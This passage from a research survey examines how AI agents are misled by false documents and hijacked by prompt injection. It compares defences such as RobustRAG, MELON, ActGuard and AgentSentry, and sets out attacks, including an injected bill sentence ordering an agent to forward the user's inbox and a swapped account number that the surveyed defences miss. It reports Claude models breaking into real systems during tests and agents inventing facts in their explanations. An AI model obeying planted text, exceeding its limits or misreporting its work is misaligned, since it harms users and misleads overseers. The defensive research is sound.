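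Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, this restored 83–99% of the correct answers that the verify prompt had replaced with false ones, depending on the model. Accuracy on true passages stayed within one percentage point of its level under the neutral prompt.

### Events after the training data end

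The same models are much more easily misled by false news about events after their training. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 43% of the false answers about earlier events and 92% of those about later ones. This is expected, because without a passage the models could answer only 1–10% of the questions about later events.

These results can also serve as a rough test of a detector. Suppose the agent's software raises an alarm whenever the model does not give the answer in the passage. The table shows how often this would happen under the neutral prompt.

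| Model | Earlier events, false passages | Earlier events, true passages | Later events, false passages | Later events, true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.3% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| o4-mini | 66.1% | 14.2% | 19.5% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.2% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.9% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 28.4% | 28.4% |

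For earlier events, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini flag false passages much more often than true ones, but the other three models do little better than flagging passages at random. For later events, only o4-mini flags false passages more often than true ones, and the difference is small. Some of these flags are unrelated mistakes, so the table doesn't show how often a model suspected the passage.

The prompt that put the model's own knowledge first was less effective on later events. It reduced how often o4-mini adopted false answers from 82% to 75%, and lowered accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points.

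Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its grades in one sample, but the two models could share errors. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a grader, sometimes marked answers wrong because they conflicted with its own knowledge, even though they matched the reference answers.

### When true news looks false

A model that relies on old knowledge can also reject true documents. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's Gemini 3, which had training data ending in 2024 and no internet access at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model denied that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it dismissed news articles and images from that year as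 fabricated when Karpathy showed them to it. It accepted the date and apologised once it could search the web.

Doubting the articles was reasonable, since Karpathy could have made them up. Search results were better evidence because he did not control them. Doubting the date was harder to justify, but before 2025, much of what people wrote about late 2025 was fiction or forecast. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which a writer asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events and its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario".

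On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Wired* asked four AI services about it that morning, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that claims about it came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's Gemini got the news right.

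*Wired* attributed the errors to old training data, but *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) concludes that ChatGPT had failed to start a search the first time. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Perplexity told *Wired* that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it. If so, wrongly flagging the question contributed to the system's false answer.

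Researchers have measured several related errors, but none of their figures isolates the outright denial of true news:

- With a true passage about a later event, the models in Lai and Huang's study answered correctly 72–87% of the time under the neutral prompt. The verify prompt reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 72% to 56%, mainly because it declined to answer more often.
- *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their training data ended. They declined to answer at rates from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Declining is a better response than denying that the event happened.
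- *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about the latest results of recurring events. Before any training to follow instructions, the models gave an answer that was current for their training data only 4% of the time, and an older one 81% of the time. A model can therefore be out of date even relative to what it was trained on.

A wrong belief can also come from the prompt. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests after a prompt told them they were in a simulation, and that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Fresh copies of one model were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when they saw each piece in isolation. This suggests that the wrong belief, combined with reasoning biased towards continuing the task, led the model to discount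 good evidence.

A model's knowledge becomes less reliable over time, but some facts change faster than others. The capital of France is unlikely to change within two years, whereas a president can lose office overnight. An agent that knows today's date and when its training data ended could be more tolerant of surprising claims about presidents than about capitals, and could search the web before rejecting them. But an attacker can present a lie as recent news. Without a search, GPT-5.1 would accept about nine in ten such lies if it did as badly as in Lai and Huang's test.

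## Does comparing several sources catch lies that memory cannot?

A false report about last week may not contradict anything a model learned in training, but it may contradict other pages the agent can find today. The agent can test its sources by working out an answer from each one separately, comparing the answers, and discarding those that disagree with the rest. This is similar to how a satellite navigation receiver checks its signals by leaving out each satellite in turn.

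### One answer per page

An agent's software usually puts all the pages into one prompt and the model writes a single answer, so a false page can change how the model interprets the true ones. For example, the false page might include a claim that the figure on every other site comes from an outdated draft.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that prevents this. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and gives them to a model before it answers. The paper's method, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap, and the model answers the question from each group alone, so a false passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The software then extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur often enough, and asks the model for a final answer based on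 them. In a second version, the software instead combines the groups' predictions for each next word as the model writes.

Suppose an agent is looking up an airline's customer-service number. It reads ten pages one at a time, produces an answer from each, and keeps any number that appears in at least three answers. A fraudster who controls two of the pages can't get a fake number past this rule, whatever those pages contain. The real number passes if the agent extracts it from at least three of the eight honest pages. If the fraudster controls a third page, both numbers pass and the agent has to choose between them. If only two pages list the real number, the rule discards it even when there is no fraudster.

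With this kind of counting, Xiang and colleagues could prove a minimum quality for the final answer to some of the questions they tested, even against an attacker who knows the method and can write anything in the injected passages. But the proof holds only if the number of those passages is limited.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also gets one answer per document, but it then uses a second model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps a set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favoring those that rank higher in the search results. This preference helps only if the attacker can't manipulate the ranking. The number of possible subsets doubles with each added document and exceeds a quadrillion at fifty, so for large collections *ReliabilityRAG* examines samples instead, which preserves only part of its guarantee.

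In *PRA-RAG* (2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues convert combinations of retrieved texts into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They then find the smallest ball that contains a majority of the points and use its centre. Liu and Papadimitratos's phone similarly looked for the place where most groups of satellites and access points agreed. PRA-RAG has a proven limit on how far poisoned texts can shift the result, and in the best case it reduced one attack's success rate to 1%. Tan and colleagues also point out that existing defences often become unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content, which is when an agent most needs to compare sources.

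All these guarantees assume a limit on how many of the retrieved documents an attacker can corrupt. That assumption is weaker for web pages than for satellites, because anyone can publish another page, while launching a satellite is expensive.

Discarding outliers can also remove good offers, a problem that satellite receivers don't have. All satellite signals should imply the same position, but sellers set their own prices. The cheapest flight to Lisbon always differs in price from the other offers, and it is the one the user wants. Comparing pages works for facts that several sources can report, such as the airline's cancellation policy, but it can't show whether a particular seller will keep a promise.

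### Five sources, or one source five times

Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Copying quickly removes this advantage.

| How the five sources get their information | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| All five independently | 5.8% |
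| Two from the same original, three independently | 10.4% |
| Three from the same original, two independently | 20% |
| All five from the same original | 20% |

If three of the five sources copy the same original, they always form the majority, so the majority is no more reliable than a single source. Copying also weakens the evidence from agreement. A source that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give an answer when that answer is true as when it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. When five independent sources agree, their ratios multiply to 1,024, but five copies of one source have a combined ratio of only 4.

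These figures describe honest mistakes. If an attacker writes three of the five pages, the majority is wrong every time.

To compare sources properly, a model must give little weight to repetition, but models tend to give it a lot. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 web passages on 1,635 controversial questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave models passages that opposed their initial answer, using different passages in one version of the test and rewordings of a single passage in the other.

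| Model | Answers changed by different passages | Answers changed by rewordings of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only one or two passages, different passages persuaded Llama 3.1 70B more than reworded ones did, but the reverse was true as the number grew. This may be partly because the questions had, on average, fewer than five genuine passages on each side, while a model can produce any number of rewordings. The questions are also controversial, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reworded passage adds no evidence, so it should not be more persuasive than a different one.

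When the prompt already contained a passage on each side, models changed their answers less often. Llama 3.1 70B then gave more weight to different passages than to rewordings of the same passage, though smaller models did not always do so. An agent might therefore benefit from searching for opposing views. Naphade also suggests removing duplicates before the model reads the passages. That would catch rewordings, but probably not three articles that one attacker wrote from scratch.

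Naphade also removed documents one at a time to measure how much each influenced the answer. When asked which document mattered most, Llama 3.1 70B chose the right one for only 26% of the questions. Developers who want to know whether a single page determined their agent's answer should rerun the question without that page instead of asking the model.

### One false article among thousands

The experiments in the previous section tested claims that models could partly check against memory. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, made memory almost useless. They had GPT-5 invent four worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and write questions about them. They dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without the articles in at least two of four attempts, leaving 587 questions.

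Six models answered each question ten times, using one tool to search the articles and another to read them. They then did the same with one plausible false article at the top of their first search results. One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave it as $2.5 million, but the false article said $8.7 million. It cited a study that did not exist in that world and claimed that the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law.

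| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so their results say nothing about the false article's effect.

The agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds, and the prompt told them to be sceptical and compare several sources. They rarely searched more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

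In those runs, GPT-5 had enough evidence to find the right answer by counting how many articles supported each one. RobustRAG's approach would probably have worked on this question, because several articles state the correct penalty. But Shah and Ozgur designed the benchmark to require information from several articles. Reading each article in isolation protects the agent from a false page, but it also prevents the agent from combining that information.

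People did much better with the same search tools. On 50 questions from one world, they answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. They knew that the world was invented and that any source might be unreliable, but they did not know when a false article was present. They may have remembered some answers, since each question came up in both conditions. Shah and Ozgur use this result only to show that the questions are answerable, and they call the sample small.

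OpenAI has since replaced all six models. Current agents may do better, but the drop was so large that it is unsafe to assume a prompt alone will make them compare sources reliably.

### When the model is given the answer to the check

A model might fail because it doesn't look for contrary evidence or doesn't use the evidence it has. Schlichtkrull tested the second possibility on 19 models in 60 scenarios, ten each on finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products. The models had to decide whether to pass documents on to the user. One document advertised an investment scheme that supposedly returned 8–12% a month.

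Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both. The table shows how often five of the models still passed it on.

| Model | No check | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
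| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models, and using both worked at least as well as the warning alone. But Schlichtkrull prepared the warning and the fact-check and put them in the prompt, so the experiment measured how well models use a correct check that someone else has done.

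Real checks are less reliable. Schlichtkrull cites figures showing that the best automated systems correctly judge 60–65% of real-world claims. If GPT-4.1 received a correct fact-check for 60% of the attacks and none for the rest, it would pass on 63% of them (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 90%), compared with 45% if every attack were correctly fact-checked. The result could be worse if the fact-checker sometimes endorsed a lie.

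Sometimes an agent will find nothing to compare. Donations usually peak just after a disaster, and Schlichtkrull notes that users may want the agent to act before good evidence about a new charity is available online. When the models had no check, they passed on 99.5% of the fraudulent charity documents.

The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because all 60 documents were attacks. A model that refused to pass on anything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B may be very good at using fact-checks, or it may reject any document that comes with a criticism. In the second case, a dishonest seller could get an agent to reject an honest competitor by publishing a false warning about it.

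Telling Grok 3 not to blindly trust sources helped a little. With xAI's official published instructions for its Grok assistant, which include this advice, the model passed on 65% of the documents without adding a fact-check or source warning. When Schlichtkrull removed the advice, the figure rose to 70%. Most of the 19 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced by newer ones.

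### Cases where the suspicious edit is honest

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) included false alarms in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* They had agents act as Wikipedia reviewers, Reddit moderators and shop administrators. The first page was often misleading, and the decisive evidence was elsewhere. They tested eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

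In seven of the Wikipedia cases, an automatic filter had flagged an edit that complied with the rules. The models scored 73.6% on average on these cases. The scoring gave 80% credit for some alternative decisions, so this figure is not exactly the share of honest edits they approved. Seven cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

The agents mostly reached their decisions without comparing sources. In the Wikipedia cases, they opened about 30% of the pages they needed, mostly the starting page, which the software loaded automatically. Hints about where to look led them to slightly more of the right pages, but their average decision score on Wikipedia did not improve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 10.9 points.

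The models did worst, scoring 10.2%, on seven other Wikipedia cases where the sources only appeared to be independent. The clue was that three accounts had made similar edits within a short period. To recognise the campaign, an agent had to check the editors' profiles and edit times as well as the text. An agent that doesn't do this may count three accounts controlled by one person as three independent sources.

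An agent's own account of its investigation is weak evidence that it compared sources. In 12.6% of all runs, agents invented facts in their explanations, sometimes citing pages they had never opened. A log of the pages the software retrieved is more reliable.

### Research agents and a single false document

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report, so they have more chances to compare sources than an agent that answers one question. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it, and added some of them to the search results. They counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

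No report was misled without the false documents. On average, one false document misled 54.7% of reports, three misled 61.0%, and five misled 58.3%, so repeating the lie in more documents added little. The table shows the effect of other changes to the documents, with up to three used per task.

| What varied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Time of first appearance | At the start 40.5%, during the research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
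| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, mixed 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Apparent authority of the source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |

A document that arrives just before the agent starts writing is the most dangerous, probably because the agent does no further research that might challenge it. Software could require a new search whenever a late source changes the conclusion. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference. Shah and Ozgur suspected that models rely too much on the top result, but they tested only that position. These newer findings suggest that an attacker may not need the top spot.

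Some of the lies were difficult to contradict because they described things that do not exist. One document claimed that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted a new feature in a chemistry program. Honest writers would not bother to deny this, but the feature's absence from the program's own manual can still be evidence against it, since the manual ought to describe a feature that nearly everyone uses. To find such evidence, the agent has to think of a source that would mention the feature if it were real, and then check it.

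The models could recognise the lies when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues rewrote or discarded any document that even one of five models with search tools accepted, so all five judged every document in the final collection to be misleading. This does not show how often the models would reject a true document. But three of the five also powered the research agents, and in the standard test 50–76% of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusions.

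The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had endorsed the false conclusions in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling it to rely only on primary or independent sources for important claims reduced this to 37–57%. Adding a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both reduced it to 15–62%, though one model did worse with both than with either alone. The second agent used the same model and searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it could find the lie again and treat it as confirmation. Checking the report against a separate collection might have worked better.

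Google's Gemini Deep Research did better against a single false document, endorsing its conclusion in 27% of reports, but three documents raised this to 54%. It was also more sensitive to a document's authority, and followed low-authority documents in only 8% of reports. The researchers couldn't alter Google's search results, so they supplied the false documents as local files. These figures might overstate the risk from the open web, because an assistant may reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a web page.

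### Three agents that have read the same page

Developers can also have several agents discuss a question so that they catch one another's mistakes. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether discussion itself helps. They took three copies of a model, gave a false passage to one, two or all three of them, and let them debate. For comparison, they took a majority vote among three copies given the same passages but unable to communicate. They used three open-weight models and questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality.

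When one of the three agents had read the false passage, debating was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On the moral questions, debating was 7–12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others when a plain vote would have overruled it. The others adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0–17% when it spoke first.

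When two or all three agents had read the false passage, a simple vote would mostly produce the false answer. Debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points over voting in these cases, though Llama 3.3 benefited less than the other two models. A developer would therefore need to know how many agents were misinformed to choose the better method. Debate also takes several times as much computing.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable took less computation. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage. When the passage was true, the effect ranged from a 6-point loss to a 3-point gain, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Unlike Lai and Huang's "verify" prompt, which backfired, this warning did not tell models to base their answers on the passage.

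Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7–8 points. Becker and colleagues think the list came too late, because the agents had already stated their answers.

The debates used only passages that two of the three models had judged misleading beforehand, and these were unusually effective lies. Even so, three agents that have read the same false page don't provide three independent opinions. After debating it, they were 16–45 points less accurate than a single copy of the model that had never seen the page.

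## Can expectations drawn from the user's task reveal a hijacked agent?

The user's request reaches an agent before any web page or email does, and an attacker who only plants text in those sources can't change the request. That makes it a more independent check than a second agent that has read the same page. The software around the agent can use the request to predict what a tool should return, which tool the agent should call next, or whose instructions it should follow. If a prediction fails, the agent may be following planted instructions.

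Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. An attacker has added a sentence to the bill telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. Nothing in the user's request would lead the agent to expect such a sentence, or any outgoing email.

### The form of the data

To pay the bill, the agent needs a payee, an amount, a due date and an account number. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that uses such expectations. Before a tool runs, the software prompts the model to specify what data the tool should return, in what format, and within what limits, such as 0 to 120 for an age. After the tool runs, the software prompts the model to extract only the data that fit those specifications, and passes nothing else to the agent. The sentence about the inbox isn't one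 of the four items needed to pay the bill, so the agent never sees it. The isolation is incomplete, however, because the model still reads that sentence when extracting the data.

Extraction is less useful when the agent needs the whole text, for example to summarise an email. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second step. The software shows the text to the model and checks whether the model requests a tool in response. If it does, the software instructs the model to delete the words that triggered the request.

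This second step often deletes harmless text. Qwen3-32B completed 84% of harmless tasks without a defence, 64% with extraction alone and 42% with the second step alone. Yu and colleagues found that models with longer reasoning were more likely to mistake ordinary data for a command.

### The next action

PlanGuard checks each tool call in two stages against the list of actions that its planner made from the user's request. In the first stage, the software approves any call that matches the list exactly and blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. This stage would block the attempt to forward the inbox. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, a language model decides in the second stage whether the difference matters. For example, the planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent might write it as "lastweek".

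Exact matching alone would be impractical. In Gong and Deng's tests, adding a second stage, in which a model judges the mismatch, cut the false alarm rate from 27% to 1% in one group of cases and from 38% to 3% in another. But this model is less isolated than the planner, because it also reads the agent's stated reason for the call, which the agent wrote after reading the attacker's text.

An agent often can't know which tools it will need until it has seen what the earlier ones return. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared complete plans with predictions made one step ahead. Without any attack, complete plans matched what the agent did in only 10–16% of cases, depending on the model, while the one-step predictions were right in 59–72%. PlanGuard's check is less strict than this comparison, because an action has to be on the planned list but can come at any point.

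In ActGuard, the agent names one to three tools that it might call next each time it acts. Since even these predictions often fail when there is no attack, ActGuard doesn't treat a failure as an alarm. It treats it as a reason to look for the passage that caused the unexpected choice. The software removes one passage at a time from what the agent has read and measures how much the odds change. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score for a passage is

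score = ln(odds of the chosen tool over the expected tool, with the passage / the same odds without it)

Suppose the agent expected to make a payment but chose to send an email. The odds of email over payment are 3 to 1 with the inbox sentence in the prompt and 1 to 80 without it. The sentence therefore multiplies the odds by 240, which gives it a score of about 5.5. Any passage with a score above zero goes to another language model, the verifier, which checks whether it is an injection. If the verifier flags the passage, the software deletes it and the agent chooses again.

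An agent can call an expected tool with the wrong details. So when the agent calls a tool it predicted, ActGuard searches the earlier tool outputs for the passages that the call's details, such as an address or a file name, came from. The verifier then judges those passages. Without this check, attacks on one group of everyday tasks succeeded 24.5% of the time, up from 3%.

### Dependence on the request

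A hijacked agent would forward the inbox whatever the user had asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this into a test. When an attack succeeds, the agent's next action depends on the tool outputs but hardly at all on the request:

P(action | request, tool outputs) ≈ P(action | tool outputs)

MELON reruns the model with the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent's next tool call in the original run closely resembles a call from the rerun, MELON stops the agent before the call goes through. For emails, it compares the recipients but not the contents. It also keeps the calls from earlier reruns, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.

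Many injections that work on a model with no other task fail to divert an agent that is working on a user's task. A simpler rule that raised an alarm whenever the second run produced a tool call would stop the agent in those cases too, interrupting the user's task for no benefit.

MELON has trouble when users ask the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Such requests accounted for all nine false alarms it raised on 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks, which may be true, but the users did want the agent to carry out the instructions.

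*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the tool output as well as the request. It removes passages that look like instructions and checks whether the agent would still take the same action for the same user. If the agent no longer takes the action, the action depended on those passages. It also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool outputs, since an injection can influence an agent for some time before it leads to a harmful action.

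After an alarm, AgentSentry continues the task with the cleaned text. On 560 office tasks under attack, the full version completed 92% of the users' tasks, while a version that stopped at each alarm completed 55%. No attack succeeded against either version. A navigation receiver that falls back on its coasting position has a similar advantage over one that shuts down.

### The model's internal state and stated intentions

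TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues presented in *Get my drift?* (2025), records the model's internal activations after the model has read the user's request, and again after it has read the outside text. It subtracts the first set from the second, and a trained classifier uses the difference to predict whether the model has taken on a new task.

This difference resembles an innovation in that the attacker's text can't affect the first set of activations, but that first set doesn't predict the second. An honest bill also changes the activations, because the model has to take in the amount and the date. The difference is closer to the correction a Kalman filter makes after a measurement, which shows how far the new input moved the estimate. A receiver can also calculate how large its innovations should normally be, whereas TaskTracker has to learn from examples what a harmless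 change looks like. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) warns that trained detectors, including those that use activations, can generalise poorly or fail against adaptive attackers.

IntentGuard makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, at the start of its reasoning and again at the end. It then searches the prompt for the source of each instruction. For example, it might trace "pay the bill" to the user but "forward the inbox" to the bill itself. It can then ask the user to confirm the instruction that came from the bill, or delete the passage containing it and run the model again.

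IntentGuard needs the model to list its intentions honestly, because it doesn't try to prevent the model from forming an intention to obey the attacker. Kang and colleagues checked this honesty by comparing Qwen3-32B's lists with what it did during a strong attack. The model listed and carried out 19% of all the instructions in the test, and carried out another 11% without listing them. It therefore left out more than a third of the instructions it carried out, though some of those may have been the user's own.

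### Predicting the observation itself

A navigation filter predicts the next measurement. The equivalent for an agent would be a learned world model that predicts what the next page or email will contain and flags anything surprising. None of the methods above does this. Tool Result Parsing predicts only the form of the data, and ActGuard predicts only the names of tools.

Some detectors measure how unpredictable a text is to a language model, a quantity called perplexity. They assume that a planted command interrupts the flow of the surrounding text. According to Gong and Deng, these detectors raise many false alarms on complex but harmless text. A world model could improve on them by accounting for which tool the agent called and why. But agents usually read pages to learn something they don't know, so the most useful sentence on a page may also be the least predictable.

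A world model might predict that the account number on the bill has eight digits, but if it couldn't predict which digits, it would rate a false number as likely as the genuine one. Given the same company's earlier bills, the model could predict the usual number with confidence, and a changed number would stand out. But that prediction would come from the earlier bills, not the user's request, and it would cause a false alarm if the company changed banks.

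### Security gained and usefulness lost

The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often agents completed harmless tasks, first without each defence and then with it. The AgentDyn benchmark has longer tasks than AgentDojo, and some of AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools, and Mind2Web consists of tasks on real websites. A dash means the researchers used other measures.

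| Defence | Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Result Parsing, both steps | AgentDojo | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% | – |
| Tool Result Parsing, both steps | AgentDojo | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 28.9% | – |
| Tool Result Parsing, both steps | AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% | – |
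| PlanGuard | InjecAgent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% → 0.0% | – | 1.5% |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | – |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% | – |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 60.0% | – |
| MELON | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 9.3% |
| MELON | AgentDojo | o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 57.7% → 50.5% | – |
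| MELON | AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | – |
| IntentGuard | AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | 46.8% → 4.3% | 77.3% → 77.3% | 0.0% |
| IntentGuard | AgentDojo | gpt-oss-20b | 49.1% → 5.1% | 64.9% → 64.9% | 0.0% |
| IntentGuard | Mind2Web | Qwen3-32B | 46.2% → 5.2% | 84.0% → 81.0% | 0.0% |
| IntentGuard | Mind2Web | gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% → 6.1% | 74.0% → 74.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentSentry | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 76.3% | 2.1% |
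| AgentSentry | AgentDojo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% → 0.0% | 72.2% → 75.3% | 5.2% |
| AgentSentry | AgentDojo | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0.0% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 4.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. The figures for Tool Result Parsing come from the most effective of three attacks, while those for MELON and AgentSentry are averages over different sets of attacks.

PlanGuard's result needs the most qualification. To make the agent vulnerable enough for a clear test, Gong and Deng told it to obey any command in a tool's output. The attacks in InjecAgent use 62 tools and the users' tasks use 17, so most of the attacks probably called a tool that the plan didn't include. The first stage alone stopped every attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well PlanGuard handles attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details.

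Tool Result Parsing stopped almost all attacks, but with it Qwen3-32B failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A lighter version uses only the extraction step but gives the model the whole conversation. With that version, Qwen3-32B completed 72% of harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time, averaged over the three attacks and a run with no attack, compared with 10.3% without a defence.

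Gemini 2.5 Flash was five times as successful at harmless tasks with ActGuard, which is odd because a security check shouldn't have that effect. ActGuard also changes the format in which the agent plans its actions, which may have suited that model better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already resisted most of the attacks, so ActGuard had little left to prevent, and the model completed fewer harmless tasks with ActGuard than without it.

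IntentGuard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, but 97 tasks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

Estimates of how much a defence disrupts harmless tasks also vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions and found that MELON raised false alarms on 23.7% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 9.3% in its designers' test. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 78% to 57%. Task Shield, which checks whether each step serves the user's goal, had a similar false-alarm rate of 22.7% and let 4.9% of attacks succeed.

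AgentSentry did best in that comparison, which its own designers ran. With each model, none of 949 attacks succeeded, so the true success rate for such attacks is probably below 0.4%. It did worse on a set of tasks in which the injection took effect only later, passed through the agent's memory or came in several pieces. In that set, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. It also roughly doubled the time each task took.

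Even a fairly small loss of usefulness can outweigh the benefit when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks contain an attack. According to its designers' figures for GPT-4o, MELON would prevent between one and two successful attacks but cause the agent to fail about 1,240 harmless tasks it could otherwise have completed. That would hardly be worthwhile for an agent that sorts newsletters, though it could be for one that moves large sums of money.

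### The right payment to the wrong account

Suppose the attacker removes the sentence about the inbox and instead changes the account number on the bill. The agent pays the correct amount on the correct date, as the user asked, but the money goes to the attacker.

Every method above would probably miss this:

- Tool Result Parsing expects an account number and finds one in the right format. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a similar example, in which a user asks the agent to pay a doctor and the agent looks up an email address that the attacker has replaced.
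- PlanGuard has a payment on its list but, as with the £95 flight, no account number to compare the false one with.
- ActGuard traces the number back to the bill and sends that passage to the verifier. But Wang and colleagues instruct the verifier to treat an account number in a bill as harmless, because the agent needs one to pay it.
- MELON's second run may or may not try to pay the bill. Either way, it would do the same with the genuine number, so the result can't distinguish between the two.
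- TaskTracker looks for a new task, and there isn't one.
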